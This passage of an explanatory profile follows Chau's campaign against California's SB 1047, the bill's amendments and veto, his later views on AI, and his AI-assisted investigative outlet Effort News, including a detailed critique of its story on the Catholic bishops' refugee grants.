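Transformer made its objections to the SB 1047 campaign in an article mainly about Chau's remarks on race and women, which it describes as racist and sexist. The article quotes a January 2024 post about deepfakes in which Chau wrote that "George Floyd was a deepfake" and called Floyd, a Black man murdered by a police officer in 2020, a "domestic abuser," an accusation Transformer says is false. It also reports that Chau repeatedly called the United States a "Black Supremacist country," joked about a Black Harvard president needing a white man to feed her answers, and described a large share of Gen Z women as "literally undateable." Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

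The article mostly quotes Chau's public posts, so readers can judge the wording for themselves, though short excerpts leave out the context. The posts have no bearing on whether Chau read SB 1047 correctly, but they mattered for the broad coalition he had described to Politico, since Democrats control California's legislature and few of them would want to appear beside him.

### The amendments and the veto

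The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed in August differed from the April text in several ways relevant to AFTF's complaints. The right-hand column follows Brookings's account of the final bill.

| | April 16 text | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or performance similar to a 2024 model of that size | Very large models costing over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune |
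| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models, with fewer duties |
| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| Attorney General can sue | For any violation | Only after critical harm, or when it is imminent |
| Standard for safety plans | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

The cost thresholds addressed two of Chau's better objections. The bill would no longer cover a startup that cheaply matched an older model's performance, and a company that spent heavily on retraining (fine-tuning) someone else's model would have duties of its own.

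In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau concedes that the bill had "genuinely improved", above all on criminal liability, but says that it had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. He still wrongly claims that researchers would have been arrested under the earlier version for publishing open-source models. He also argues that the state had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only". There is some truth to this, because the new board would still have issued guidance and set the thresholds for coverage, and the California Assembly calls it a new state agency, but Brookings considers it a streamlined replacement for a broader body.

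He accused Wiener of holding back the changes until August to control the news coverage. Wiener told KQED that he made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom during a severe budget shortfall. On the Lawfare podcast, Wiener said that he was "not wedded" to the division and that the AI company Anthropic had proposed removing it. According to Brookings, Anthropic also asked for the limit on the Attorney General's lawsuits. Brookings considers that the most significant amendment and thinks it made the bill much less protective.

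AFTF may still have had some influence. Brookings concludes that legislators changed the bill partly to satisfy opposition based on misconceptions, and quotes the lines about "police powers" and "thoughtcrime" as the most hyperbolic example, without naming AFTF. But the far better-known startup accelerator Y Combinator was also telling people that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, so AFTF's share of the effect was probably small. The claim that seems to have worked was also the least accurate one, which makes it uncomfortable to take credit for the effect.

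Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists AFTF among the industry groups opposed to the bill, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li also opposed it, and either would have carried more weight with a Democratic governor than a new Washington nonprofit. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and did not adopt AFTF's view of the danger.

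## Leaving Washington and founding Effort News

Chau left Alliance for the Future (AFTF) in 2025, probably between February and May. He was still its executive director that January. His note on the restored Yarvin interviews, which Play Podcasts dates to May 26, refers to "my time in DC", so he evidently considered that time over. Nine days later, the author note to *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (Chau, 2025) described him as the founder of "a stealth AI startup" and did not mention AFTF. By March 2026, AFTF's website listed him as a former executive director. Neither Chau nor AFTF seems to have given a public reason for his departure.

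Chau's writing from early 2025 is more triumphant than anything from the SB 1047 campaign. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The next day, Chau wrote in *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, published on From the New World, that Vance had "exceeded all expectations". Chau blamed the Biden administration's AI policy on what he called the "SBF strategy", in which a large company asks Congress for strict rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. He named it after Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried had invested in Anthropic and funded AI safety groups, and after his downfall the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz funded many of the same groups. Chau inferred that the safety movement and Anthropic were colluding.

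As a reader commented under the essay, this is a version of regulatory capture, which is common in many industries. But the financial ties don't show that the people who took the money were insincere, and the theory fits SB 1047 badly. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill's enforcement, and the final text covered only very expensive models, which spared most of the startups that such a strategy is supposed to crush.

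AFTF's website still lists its original board but no new executive director. The group may be dormant, or it may not update its staff page. Chau's podcast released no episodes for at least eleven months after June 2025. He also had a second newsletter, AI Pluralism, which existed by September 2023, when The Jim Rutt Show (2023) linked to it. AFTF calls him the newsletter's "current author", but that wording probably dates from his time there, and his 2025 author note mentions only From the New World.

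### Chau's view of AI after Washington

Chau tells Infinite Loops that AFTF's founders left "AI" out of the group's name because every organization with AI in its name opposed AI. His own view fits neither of the two camps he remembers from Washington. He agrees with his opponents about the scale of the change from AI and with his allies about regulation. He says this view solidified after he left and began building more with AI.

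Chau expects AI to change society mostly by exposing bad arguments and hidden conduct. Anyone who reads a dubious claim online can ask a chatbot whether it is true, and he thinks even small, cheap models can refute a large class of popular arguments. He expects people who keep making those arguments to lose status. He compares the exposure of hidden conduct to an "encryption jubilee", in which everyone's private messages leak at once and people learn to tolerate each other's secrets.

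Jim O'Shaughnessy, the host, worried about the opposite effect, because studies had found language models more persuasive than people. Chau replied that the models persuade by being patient, avoiding condescension and taking the other person's views seriously. He may well be right, but a patient model can also argue for a false claim. Chau also concedes that AI may never convince most flat-earthers, and expects people to change their minds mainly when they have something at stake. This limits his theory quite a lot, since people have very little at stake in most of their political opinions.

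He also argues that critics should count the harm that remains once defenders have AI too, instead of listing every attack that AI makes possible. For cybersecurity, that means subtracting the new hacks that AI will prevent and the old ones that human hackers could already carry out. Some harm remains, but it could be far less than the list suggests.

I think this is the right calculation, but the answer depends on the field. A company can often fix its software soon after a model finds the flaw, while protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer. Defenders may also fall behind. When O'Shaughnessy asked why wrongdoers wouldn't use AI to bury incriminating records under useless ones, Chau said this was already happening, that he didn't really have a solution, and that his side would have to race.

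### How Effort News works

Effort News launched on August 10, 2026. Khan describes it as a seed-stage startup with Chau as chief executive. It may have grown out of the "stealth AI startup" of 2025, but Chau hasn't made the connection clear. In *US Financial Data + $$$ + AI = Insane Scandals*, a Collins and Collins podcast episode recorded just before the launch, he said he planned to publish one to three stories a week and hoped to reach one a day after hiring.

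Chau's premise is that most investigative stories begin with a source who wants them told, as Watergate did, so what the public learns depends on who has a reason to talk. Effort begins with records instead. Its best-known story, on refugee grants, came out of roughly this process:

1. Chau made a copy of the grant table of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), so that software could search it efficiently.
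2. He had a language model search the whole table for anything newsworthy or any evidence of wrongdoing. The prompt told it to look for sharp jumps in grants and to compare them with earlier reporting and legal findings.
3. Effort checked the records with AI tools and by hand.
4. People wrote the article, because Chau thinks AI models write terribly, and linked its claims to the records.

Effort also publishes searches that found nothing. Much of Chau's engineering goes into cutting costs, since language models tend to send databases wasteful queries.

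The open-ended prompt is the most unusual part. Reporters used to need a narrow hypothesis because they couldn't read everything. Chau says that if he had asked only for fraud in daycare centers, he would have missed the refugee story, which involved neither fraud nor daycare centers. But a search for anything odd in a very large table will always find something, and many grants grow for mundane reasons. Publishing the failures helps because readers can see how many attempts were made for each success. It helps most when the question was specific, since it's unclear what would count as a failure to "find something newsworthy".

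Chau estimates that his stories would have cost tens of millions of dollars to report by the old methods, if anyone could have hired enough journalists. That is hard to believe for the refugee story, because ordinary database software can rank grants by how fast they grew and a reporter can read one nonprofit's audit in an afternoon.

The claim is more believable for Effort's story on Partners for a New Economy, a European group that wants governments to stop prioritizing economic growth. Its donors give through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which handles money for 106 projects, so on paper each gift goes to the foundation. Effort used software to match the donors' own disclosures line by line with the donations, tedious work that few editors would have paid for. It traced many of the donations to heirs of 19th-century fortunes.

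Chau expects Effort's early stories to appeal mostly to the right. He says that papers such as The New York Times have already reported the ones that appeal to the left, while much of the right-wing media are "a bunch of muppets" who don't finish their investigations. That may be part of the reason, but Chau also chooses which of the model's findings to pursue. He did announce one story that embarrasses the Trump administration. It is about gas stations that the administration had promoted and that sold fuel far below the market price. Effort found what Chau calls fairly conclusive evidence of self-dealing, but had not fully established that there was a government subsidy.

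### Cherry-picked facts

O'Shaughnessy asked whether an ideologue with Chau's tools could run a million queries and build a persuasive but misleading story entirely from facts. Chau said yes in theory, but argued that this would still be better than the present, when people make things up. His example was the scare over water use in data centers, which he blamed partly on "misrepresentations of denominators". He said Effort makes hundreds of claims that anyone can check by clicking a link, so a fabrication would destroy its reputation. O'Shaughnessy answered that busy people with strong opinions don't check, and Chau agreed about human nature.

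Links are a good defense against fabrication because they let readers confirm that a number is real, but they don't help readers much in judging whether it was the right number to use.

Effort's launch story on Chinese electric cars draws a conclusion that its evidence can't support. Chau told Collins and Collins that direct subsidies come to about 1.2% of the price of a car from BYD, a leading Chinese manufacturer, or 2.3% if cheaper financing is counted. He concluded that the charge of "dumping" was fabricated. But trade law defines dumping as selling abroad for less than at home or below cost, which a company can do without any subsidy. Chau was comparing prices inside China, which can't show whether the cars were dumped.

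### The bishops' refugee grants

The refugee story drew about 1.5 million views on X, by Chau's count. Its main claim is that 81.8% of the revenue of the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) came from federal migration and refugee programs, so the media should not treat the bishops as neutral moral authorities on migration. Chau compares them to a dairy farmer who appears on television as an impartial judge of milk subsidies.

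Chau pulled the conference's audited accounts for 2023 and 2024 and took the figure from them. Migration grants and contracts brought in about $180 million, which is 81.8% of a $220 million total. But the same accounts also give a larger total of just over $300 million, which would make the share a little under 60%. The difference is an $80 million item called "net assets released from restrictions". Chau admitted to Collins and Collins that he had been rushing to launch and had never fully looked into this item. When Malcolm Collins claimed that Catholic leaders were profiting from selling church buildings, Chau suggested that this might explain it.

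"Release" is an ordinary accounting term. When donors give a nonprofit money for a particular purpose or period, its accountants record the gift as restricted revenue. Once the nonprofit spends the money as the donors wished, or the period ends, the accountants move it to the unrestricted column and call it a release. If parishioners give $10 million in 2022 for churches in Latin America and the conference spends it in 2023, the money counts as restricted revenue in 2022 and as a release in 2023.

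Chau had a reason to leave out releases, which aren't new income. But a release adds to the unrestricted column and subtracts the same amount from the restricted one, so it cancels out in the combined total. His two totals therefore almost certainly cover the unrestricted column alone. If so, his calculation omits the parishioners' $10 million in both years but counts the federal grants in full. A fairer denominator would be all new revenue, restricted and unrestricted. If new restricted gifts roughly match releases in a typical year, the federal share would be about 60%. That is still most of the revenue, so Chau's broader point holds, but the headline number is too high.

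The story also covers the growth of Preferred Communities, an HHS program for especially vulnerable refugees. Chau says it grew about a hundredfold, from around $60 million to $1.2 billion, but those figures amount to a twentyfold increase. By his account, the program capped initial grants at $4.5 million a year, but recipients won extensions that took some awards above $160 million over five years. That is about $32 million a year, or seven times the cap. This is a weakness in oversight, and probably the most useful finding in the story.

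Chau links the growth to the war in Ukraine. According to a Government Accountability Office report he cites, an estimated 47% of a $3.7 billion refugee package went to Ukrainians and the rest to other eligible groups. But he dates the first of the new grants to September 2021, five months before the invasion, when the United States was taking in Afghans evacuated from Kabul. Ukraine funding may have paid for later extensions, but it can't explain how the expansion began.

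The bishops' award from this program was about $141 million. *141 millones al año* (2026), a report on Effort's findings by the Catholic outlet InfoVaticana, presented that total as an annual figure. If the award ran for five years, like the others Chau describes, it came to about $28 million a year, roughly a sixth of the conference's migration revenue. The headline figure would then be about five times too high, even though the underlying figures came from real records.

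Chau told Infinite Loops that the organizations were "actively profiting" from the grants, but revenue isn't profit, and the conference had to spend this money on services such as finding housing. Payroll is a better measure of the conference's financial interest. By Chau's figures, about $13.4 million of the grants paid for its own staff, around a third of its total employment costs. That gives the conference a reason to want the program to continue, and journalists who quote it on refugee policy should probably mention the grants.

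Chau also claims the funding had gone "completely unnoticed" for years, but Vance had raised it in a television interview in January 2025. He cited more than $100 million in federal money and asked whether the bishops were worried about their bottom line. The bishops replied at the time that the government's payments didn't cover the full cost of the work, but they don't seem to have answered Effort directly. Chau takes the lack of pushback as a sign that the story was too solid to attack, though critics may also have felt they had already had this argument.

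By the time Effort published, the bishops had lost most of this business. The Trump administration suspended their resettlement contract in January 2025, and letters dated February 26 ended two agreements immediately, according to Catholic News Agency's *State Department cancels U.S. bishops' contracts for refugee settlement*. *U.S. bishops end lawsuit against Trump administration over refugee resettlement* (Christian, 2026) reports that the bishops sued and dropped the case a year later. In the meantime, USCCB had announced that it would not renew its remaining agreements on refugees and children, and blamed the government's cancellations. Malcolm Collins suspected that the bishops had quit to avoid helping white South African refugees, but Chau corrected him, saying that the Episcopal Church's agency, not the Catholic bishops, had given that reason.

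This provides a test of the charge that money shaped the bishops' views. According to EWTN News' *U.S. bishops post $43.6M gain despite refugee-program revenue plunge* (2026), the conference cut staff but still had a surplus, so its finances overall didn't depend on the grants. Its position didn't change. In May 2026 the administration made room for 10,000 more refugees, all of them Afrikaners, and the bishops renewed their call to admit others in need, including people persecuted for their faith, in USCCB's *Offering Refuge to the Vulnerable and Persecuted Is a Founding Principle*. They may hope that a later president will restore the contracts, but the simpler explanation is that their views were sincere even while they received government money.
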